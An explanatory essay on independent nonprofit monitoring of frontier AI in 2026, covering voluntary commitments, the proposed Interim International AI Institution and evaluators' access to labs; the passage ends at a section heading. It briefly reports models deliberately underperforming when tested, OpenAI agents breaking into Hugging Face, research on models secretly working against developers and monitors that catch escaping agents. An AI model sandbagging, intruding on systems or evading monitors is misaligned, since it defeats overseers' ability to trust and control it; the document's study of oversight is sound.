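# Independent nonprofit monitoring of AI risks before binding regulation exists

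## The gap in regulation and the proposal to fill it with foundation money

In independent monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI), groups that AI companies neither own nor direct examine those companies and their systems. Nonprofit organisations and university researchers do most of this work, and foundations pay for much of it. The monitors test AI models for dangerous abilities, review developers' safety claims, publish their findings and press companies to fix problems. They have no power to compel anyone, and they need the consent of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to examine those models before release.

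Independent nonprofit monitoring of AI risks developed while there was little enforceable law. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders, whereas a voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no authority can enforce as such. For frontier models, voluntary commitments have so far filled much of the role that law fills in aviation or medicine, and outside groups have done part of the checking that government inspectors would otherwise do.

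### The pacing problem and the law in late 2026

The usual explanation for the shortage of law is the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than legislatures and regulators can write rules for it. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, find the same pattern in stem cell research, genetic testing, synthetic biology and driverless cars, though they think AI moves faster than any of these. The lag continues after a law passes. The European Union's legislature was the quickest of the large democratic ones, but its AI Act, passed in 2024, set transition periods of between six months and three years before different provisions applied.

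Harris and Deb add that a developer can leave, or threaten to leave, any jurisdiction that regulates it, an obstacle that faster lawmaking would not remove. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, threatened to withdraw the company's products from Europe if the AI Act forced developers to disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, refused to give way, and Altman took the threat back. A small country or a single American state has less bargaining power than the EU, with its large market.

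Binding duties on AI developers are patchy in late 2026. The AI Act requires developers who do business in Europe to assess the risks of their systems and take precautions against them, but outside evaluation of large developers' models is only a recommendation there, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most prominent House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision in November. American states have gone further. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes state laws that require transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. (NPR wrote that no law mandates third-party evaluation, which is consistent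 with the Illinois law only if an audit does not count as such an evaluation.) But Colorado retreated in May 2026, replacing its 2024 AI Act with a version that relies on notices to the public, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

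Slow lawmaking explains only part of the gap. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, which is a choice about how much law there should be. The trade group CCIA also objects to the number of state laws and wants one national standard in their place. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent requirements fall hardest on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, responded by raising the pacing problem. He objected to a draft federal bill that would bar some state rules for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate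 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that the speakers still agreed that AI needs more oversight.

A temporary substitute for law has a natural end date if the law is merely late, but if a government prefers not to legislate, the substitute may have to last as long as that preference does.

### Three rounds of promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and in September it added eight more. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks, to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws. The commitments did not specify how much testing was enough or how independent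 the experts had to be.

A second round followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul led jointly by the South Korean and British governments. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them, by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework was to define levels of risk that the company considered intolerable, and the company was not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments were looser on outside scrutiny, requiring companies only to explain how, if at all, external bodies took part in their risk assessments. Even so, the frameworks were useful to monitors, who could now compare a company's conduct with its own written policy.

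The federal government then set up its own testing arrangement under an executive order of 2 June 2026. Officials can examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but Newsday noted that developers take part voluntarily. Outsiders could not see how the arrangement worked. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates was still urging the president on 9 September to publish the framework behind it.

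On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments. The one-page accord describes four layers of control. Technical controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour in training and in use. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they operate as intended. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator.

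The external-auditor clause is firmer than anything on outside scrutiny in the two earlier texts, but it leaves most of the important choices to the company. As Business Standard pointed out in *US AI accord*, the document names no common auditor or testing method. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe enough to release. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, similarly objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". The findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers Crowell & Moring described includes publication. The auditor also does not have to be a nonprofit. Two weeks before the signing, Anthropic had announced the field's first embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. They came from Accenture,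 a consulting firm that also has a business relationship with Anthropic.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for a breach, as MercoPress noted in *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Its defenders can point out that, under the text, its measures might become law over time, and that the accord has since acquired dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. These targets are modest, but hiring an auditor is something a journalist or a nonprofit can check,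 unlike a general promise to test.

### The Interim International AI Institution

Two years before the accord, David Evan Harris and Anamitra Deb proposed a different way to fill the gap. They wanted foundations to fund a single organisation, the Interim International AI Institution (IIAII), immediately instead of waiting for a treaty. Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and once managed research at Meta. Deb runs the responsible technology programme of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so the paper is partly a funder's appeal to other funders.

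Harris and Deb argue that because AI products cross borders, a ban in one country does little against a tool still offered from another, such as a program that turns photographs of clothed people into sexual images. Governments therefore need to act together, but each hesitates to restrain its own industry until it knows that others will do the same. An intergovernmental body could help them coordinate, but founding one might take years or even decades. Foundations can decide quickly and can afford to lose money on an experiment, which is why some writers call their funds society's "risk capital". Harris and Deb conclude that foundations should build a working prototype of such a body now and hand it over later. They call it "interim" to acknowledge that it needs a democratic mandate in the long run.

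The price they name is "tens of millions of dollars" for three years, enough to keep 50 to 60 experts working full-time in one place, with travel and meetings. The range is wide. At $30 million, 55 experts would cost about $180,000 each per year with every overhead included; at $90 million, about $545,000. Either figure could pay for a serious policy staff. (By Harris and Deb's own rough count, US foundations gave about $100 million to AI governance and policy between 2018 and 2023, so the gift would have been large for the field without being out of reach.)

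The tasks are harder to fit into that budget. The first is to give rapid help to any government writing AI rules, through legal drafting, technical advice, translation and legislative strategy, to make national laws compatible from the start. The institution would also draft and test a global system for licensing and registering AI models, so that a legislature could adopt something already tried. It would write guidelines for developers on adversarial testing, human rights assessments and the disclosure of training data. It would bring standards bodies together, for instance on a common watermark for AI-generated content, and support research and education in the public interest.

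Harris and Deb list monitoring as a separate item. They want the institution to build tools that detect AI-driven influence campaigns on social media, track the spread of unlicensed systems that could do harm, search the dark web for systems that produce sexual abuse material, and recognise AI content that lacks a required watermark. Regulators could later require the use of such tools. Nearly all of this monitoring is for harm that occurs after release. Harris and Deb also list guidelines for testing before release, but they give the institution no role in examining frontier developers' unreleased models, which the best-known evaluation nonprofits have since concentrated on.

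One item seems to exceed the institution's powers as well as its budget. Harris and Deb propose a global version of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power. They would obtain part of the capacity by "requiring" AI companies to reserve some of theirs for vetted researchers. A body set up by foundations cannot require this, but it could ask companies to do it or persuade a government to legislate.

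Harris and Deb cite two precedents from the United Nations system. In 1997, while the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in UN dues over what it considered waste, the media owner Ted Turner announced a gift of $1 billion. The money went through a new charity, the United Nations Foundation, which has since raised hundreds of millions of dollars from other donors. A UN fund with an advisory board chaired by the Deputy Secretary-General governs how the UN uses the money. The other precedent is the Gates Foundation, which gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–2019. Only the United States gave more, at $893 million.

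These cases show that private money can sustain and even shape an international body, but they are weaker evidence that it can start one. States had founded the UN and the WHO half a century before Turner's gift, and both already had members, charters and established relations with governments. The IIAII would have started with staff and funds and had to gain the others later. A closer parallel, which Harris and Deb mention only in passing, is the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, a panel of 38 experts that foundations helped to fund. However, it already had the Secretary-General's backing, and its role was to advise.

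The proposal also raises the question of who would oversee the funders. Harris and Deb write that philanthropic wealth "is never apolitical" and acknowledge the controversy around earlier efforts, including those on Covid-19 vaccines. They offer only thin remedies, saying that civil society should advise the donors and that the UN Foundation's arrangements could serve as a model. The planned transfer to the UN would do more to address the concern. After three years, or sooner, the institution and its assets could pass into UN ownership, possibly through the same foundation and fund that handled Turner's gift. Harris and Deb had learned from UN officials that a small team was to grow into a full UN AI office by the end of 2025, and they intended the IIAII to work alongside that office, or to fill in for it if it was delayed.

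No foundation appears to have funded the plan. Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly has established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years, and a Global Dialogue on AI, open to every government. Finlay (2026) wrote in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a week before the first dialogue was due to open in Geneva. Panel member B. Ravindran, a computer scientist, explained in The Indian Express' *An expert member of the world’s first global scientific body on AI* that the panel reports on the science and leaves policy to the dialogue. Neither body is tasked with testing companies' models or helping legislatures draft laws, which were the core of what Harris and Deb wanted.

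A handover also looks harder than it did in 2024. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) regard the UN as a leading force in AI governance in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, but they wrote as António Guterres, who had pressed the subject throughout his term as Secretary-General, prepared to leave office. At the General Assembly in September 2026, the British prime minister called for a single set of global principles, while the presidents of the United States and Argentina rejected any pre-emptive regulation, so an institution would wait a long time for a mandate from all three governments.

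### Who monitors, and how the work proceeds

The IIAII was one of many plans for new international bodies on AI, and a literature review, *International AI Institutions*, covers forty-nine such proposals. Among them is the Global AI Observatory, proposed by Geoff Mulgan and others in 2023, which would maintain a standard database of incidents and a registry of the most important systems, and publish an annual report. The review also records an objection that applies to most of these proposals. Researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need because companies hold it, whereas climate scientists have rich data about a system they understand fairly well. A new institution would have the same difficulty getting data, even with a good budget.

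In 2026, small, scattered organisations monitor AI risks. They use different methods and depend on AI companies to different degrees. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

| Kind of monitor | What it does | What it needs from companies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
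| Evaluation nonprofit | Tests models for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, or reviews a developer's safety argument | Early access, for work on unreleased models | METR, SecureBio, Palisade Research |
| University group | Designs tests, and studies released models and company documents | Often only what is already public; sometimes data or computing credits | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models |
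| Campaign group | Compares conduct with promises, organises public pressure, lobbies for law | Nothing, though it relies on what companies disclose | Americans for Responsible Innovation, EPIC |
| Incident database | Collects and classifies reports of harm from AI systems in use | Nothing, though company reports would improve it | AI Incident Database |

The categories overlap. The Future of Life Institute both campaigns for regulation and grades companies on their safety practices, and a university laboratory may test an unreleased model under contract, as a nonprofit does. The table excludes government testing institutes, which answer to the state, and commercial auditors such as Accenture, which answer to their clients and owners. Several of the government institutes belong to an international network for AI measurement and evaluation.

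All of these groups work in four steps: access, analysis, publication and company response. The monitor may have access to a public chatbot, a model weeks before release, internal records or staff. It then analyses what it observes to judge the risk. This is rarely simple, since a test that fails to bring out a dangerous ability may mean that the model lacks it or that the tester ran out of time. Publication allows others to check the judgement, unless a contract lets the company veto the report or, more narrowly, redact confidential passages. The company may respond by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or disputing the finding, or it may say nothing. Any change it makes without a legal duty is a voluntary mitigation.

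A restriction at the first step limits the later ones. When SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its public release in 2026, the agreed period was five business days, although a standard in the field says twenty or more are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received only four days. It published these limits, but doing so could not make up for the tests it had dropped. Campaign groups and incident databases need no permission to start, but they rely on information that is already public, so a company can always reply that they do not have the full facts.

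## How monitors get access to AI systems and companies

Monitors work at four levels of access. They can study a product or model that is already public, test a model before release by agreement with its developer, examine the developer's internal models and documents, or work inside the company as embedded evaluators. Each successive level lets them see more, but usually gives the company more control over what they may publish. In the autumn of 2026, evaluators and developers argued over whether embedded evaluators had to accept the strictest limits on publishing.

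### Products and models that are already public

Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, and a tester who pays for API access can send it thousands of prompts automatically. The tester sees only answers already shaped by the developer's filters and hidden instructions. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester cannot tell whether the model is unable to explain this or was trained to refuse. The company can also change the model during the tests or close the tester's account.

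Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give monitors much more access. A tester can run the model on private computers, study its internal calculations and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer need not know, and cannot take back a downloaded copy. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) lists fifteen evaluation reports on its website, three of which it produced without the developer's involvement. Those three cover Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and a group of DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models that METR covered in June 2025. The other twelve came out of partnerships and cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

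Published weights reveal little about how the developer behaved. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the accompanying documentation. DeepSeek might have skipped the tests or kept the results private, and outsiders could not tell which. Monitors also can't test an open-weight model until its developer has released it. Transformer cites the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate although the original is no longer available.

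A monitor may learn more about an open-weight model than most access contracts would allow, but almost nothing about the company that released it.

### The legal exposure of uninvited testers

Testers must accept a developer's terms of service to open an account, and these terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or generate harmful material. Safety tests often have to attempt both. The company may then close the account. In the United States it could also sue for breach of contract or invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers, or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bars breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could produce near-copies of film stills. He opened new accounts to continue the work, and Midjourney banned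 those too.

Southen later co-wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) with Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and others. (Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They argue that fear of bans and lawsuits discourages researchers from testing models or publishing what they find. They ask developers to offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting flaws. They also ask for a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts for that work.

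The technical promise is harder to keep because a researcher who tries to extract instructions for a weapon looks much the same in the company's logs as a criminal who wants to use them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance, or that people who lose their accounts could have a proper appeal. Both remedies have drawbacks, since vetting favours researchers at well-known institutions and an appeal starts only after the ban has interrupted the work. Longpre and colleagues still prefer these remedies to companies' own researcher access programmes, in which the company chooses who takes part. After seeing an early draft of their paper, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to cover work on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, though the boundaries remained unclear.

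A company can make an exception for safety evaluation whenever it likes. Anthropic once cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models because its terms bar companies from using Claude to build competing products, but it said OpenAI could keep using them for safety evaluation, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of American press reports. OpenAI is a competitor with bargaining power, whereas a small nonprofit that lost its account would have to rely on the company's goodwill.

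Two disputes over social media show how companies have treated researchers they did not invite. The Ad Observatory, a New York University project led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. In October 2020 the company demanded that the project stop, because Facebook's terms prohibited automated data collection. The researchers refused. In August 2021 Facebook disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, which also disrupted their research on vaccine misinformation.

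Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy in line with its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Within days, an FTC official rejected that explanation and pointed out that the settlement did not prohibit good-faith research in the public interest. But the FTC did not make Facebook restore the accounts, and Facebook never sued, so no court considered whether its terms could lawfully forbid the research.

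In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the platform. X accused the group of breaching its terms by scraping posts and of improperly obtaining data from Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. It claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech" and applying a California law that lets courts throw out such suits early. X appealed.

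These outcomes suggest that an uninvited monitor in the United States is better protected against a lawsuit than against a ban. CCDH won in the first court within eight months, although a smaller group, or one in a state without a similar law, might have given in before then. The NYU researchers lost their accounts even though a federal regulator supported them. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the copyright act for research on generative AI. It attributed the researchers' difficulties mainly to the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed. The technical safe harbour may therefore matter more to AI testers than the legal one.

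### Testing before release by agreement

A tester with an agreement does not risk a ban for doing the agreed work, and can examine a model while the company still has time to delay its release. OpenAI has invited outside groups to test its models since GPT-4, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what they receive. For GPT-5, the company gave evaluators early checkpoints (versions of the model saved before release) and some results of its own tests. Groups working on cybersecurity and biological risk tried the model both with and without its safeguards. This addresses the chatbot problem above, because a model without safeguards is far less likely to refuse questions it could answer. Several groups also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can show that a model deliberately underperforms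 when it recognises a test.

Monitors with access to unreleased models can also compare versions. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reports in *Scheming research* that it compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints, which ordinary customers cannot access.

Sometimes an outside group reviews a developer's method because it lacks the resources to repeat the experiment. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment for that. OpenAI therefore showed its procedure and results to outside reviewers over several weeks, changed parts of the procedure on their advice, and published its reasons for rejecting their other suggestions. The reviewers could find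 weaknesses in the experiment, but they had to trust that OpenAI had run it as described.

Monitors who test a model before release may never see the version that customers will use. A team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), METR's predecessor, examined GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the team's warning that a reliable judgement would require it to test the final version and do its own retraining of the model. Three years later, even a government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, faced a similar problem with GPT-5.5. After six hours of expert work, the institute found a way round all of the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

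OpenAI's contracts with testers give it wide control over publication. Its 2025 post includes excerpts, one of which lets testers use their results for research only if OpenAI approves the publication in writing. The same excerpt treats results as confidential if they come from a model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not publicly released when the testers propose to publish. Read literally, that could keep a finding about an early checkpoint confidential even after the finished model goes on sale, because customers never receive that checkpoint. Another, more permissive excerpt exempts noncommercial research on the generally available version. OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it pointed to reports that METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular published after such a review. Those reports show that testers could get approval,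 but not whether needing it made them write more cautiously.

A company can end this kind of access by not inviting a tester to examine its next model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said that METR had no formal arrangements with either company. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, also spoke about companies' leverage in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, saying that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks.

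### Internal models and documents

A pre-release test covers one model that the company intends to sell. Developers also use unreleased models internally to write code and run experiments, and they have records of how those models behave. A monitor needs access to those models and records to judge risks that arise before customers use the models.

METR obtained some of this access by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the risk its models pose and explains its reasoning. In a pilot review in 2025, METR read the unredacted report and other internal material and interviewed key employees. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, which dealt with the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had removed from the public version (METR, 2026). It also shared a draft of its internal critique of the report and answered more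 than two dozen questions. METR could therefore judge whether the removed passages changed the argument.

A reviewer in this position responds to the developer's case. It can find a weak step or ask for missing evidence, but it is unlikely to discover a problem that the developer never wrote down. METR had more access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

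An investigation at OpenAI showed how much monitors depend on getting complete records from the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining the incident. The Indian Express reported that they needed six days over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They noticed the gaps because they already had enough data to see that some was missing, and a monitor with a smaller sample might not have known to ask for more.

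The two groups praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also worried that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and admitted that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. A company's power to withhold future access can affect a report even if the company never threatens to use it.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

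Embedded evaluators rely less on what the company chooses to share. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, and speak directly to staff. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which nobody can learn by testing a finished model.

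OpenAI had already tried a restricted version of such access from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher there to examine a system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive passages from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell from the summary alone whether anything was missing.

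In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged to give them "employee-like access". More than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. But sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control in private negotiations.

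The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The fear is reasonable, since a small group of experts works for several rival companies. But details of how a company trains a model may be both trade secrets and necessary for judging the risk, so a broad confidentiality rule can also remove the evidence for a finding. Anthropic said Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

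Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. The table compares them using the companies' announcements and later accounts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR at the highest of three tiers; SecureBio at the lowest | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a separate task |
| Size and duration | Six METR staff | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 |
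| Subject | METR: risks, incidents and company practices | Selected questions about how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them |
| Systems and records | For METR, internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, code, data and monitoring records, depending on the task; no access to the internal Slack messaging system |
| Staff | Employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague on alignment risk, outside the excluded categories | Some assessors may talk to pre-approved employees and can ask to talk to others |
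| Publication | No veto over METR; SecureBio needs approval | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Disputed redactions | METR can criticise them publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows that information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, however, a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner. Anthropic acknowledged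 that the parallel was imperfect.

Anthropic has three tiers for outside evaluators, which differ in access and freedom to publish. At the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question with whatever access Anthropic grants and needs the company's approval to publish. An evaluator at the middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may dispute in public. The highest tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only group in it. METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design), according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

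Anthropic does not share the architecture with evaluators because they may also work for other developers, though it said it would try to share such details when the stakes justified it. According to the French technology site Clubic, the six METR staff work separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents METR from asking its other experts to check a confidential finding.

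METR's right to publish without a veto from Anthropic is a large improvement on the older contracts. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR can tell the public if it thinks a cut was unjustified. Amodei's promise does not yet cover every evaluator. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, still needs permission to publish. Anthropic said that new partners start with less freedom while they learn how its models work and show that they can protect confidential information. It said it would consider widening SecureBio's rights after the review. Starting with less freedom is a sensible precaution against leaks, but the risk of leaks is a weaker reason to control a group's conclusions.

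OpenAI divided the work among specialists. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce, a research group that builds tools for examining AI, will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes its role closer to technical consultancy than to outside scrutiny.

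The access for these tasks is substantial. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to source code, training data, checkpoints, monitoring systems and the responsible engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run. An expert team with four months to examine one question may find more than a general inspector with access to the whole company.

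But this access is more limited than an ordinary employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read Slack. By her reading, only two of the four groups could talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantive. That rule makes it hard for an employee to raise a worry about management in confidence. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three people who worked on safety. The previous month, METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews.

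Apollo also agreed to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a fair purpose, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but undocumented account out of a report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also redact evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable.

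The chosen questions also fall short of the pledge. The newsletter thezvi objects that none of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a check that Anthropic had presented as a central use of embedding. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

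OpenAI describes these agreements as first steps. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. They plausibly meet the accord's terms, which call for an independent assessment of controls and do not mention employee-like access. They do not meet Altman's September promise, and only later phases could show whether OpenAI still intends to keep it.

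Both companies invited the evaluators voluntarily, so either can let its arrangement lapse. METR's right to publish without a veto is useful only while it has current information to publish.

### What a given level of access can establish

No public authority has settled how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define what that means in practice. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, describes the levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify in their conclusions.

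Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with limited access, which roughly matches the best existing practice. At Level 2, the auditor sees much more private information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous verification that would be reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty, under which governments would have to trust findings about a rival's developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

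Suppose a company claims that its monitoring system catches nearly every agent that tries to escape its restrictions. An auditor at Level 1 might run the system on a set of test cases and report how many it caught. At Level 2, the auditor could also draw cases from the company's real records, interview the engineers and look for agents that the system does not cover. Both results would depend on the records being genuine. To reach the upper levels, an auditor would need a way to detect whether the company had deleted records or hidden a second set of systems.

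Most testing before release is at about Level 1. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to Level 2, because its staff can look up information themselves, talk to employees and examine the company's practices as well as its models. It does not reach the upper levels, because Anthropic provides the computers and decides which internal systems METR can enter. OpenAI's agreements are harder to place. Apollo may establish a good deal about whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert their developers, but that would justify little confidence about the company's security or release decisions.

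METR's work on DeepSeek and Qwen falls outside the scale because AVERI defines an audit as based on private information. But a tester with open weights can retrain a model and measure its abilities directly, which many auditors of closed models cannot do. This can provide stronger evidence of what a model can do than a Level 1 audit does.

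## How evidence becomes a judgement about risk

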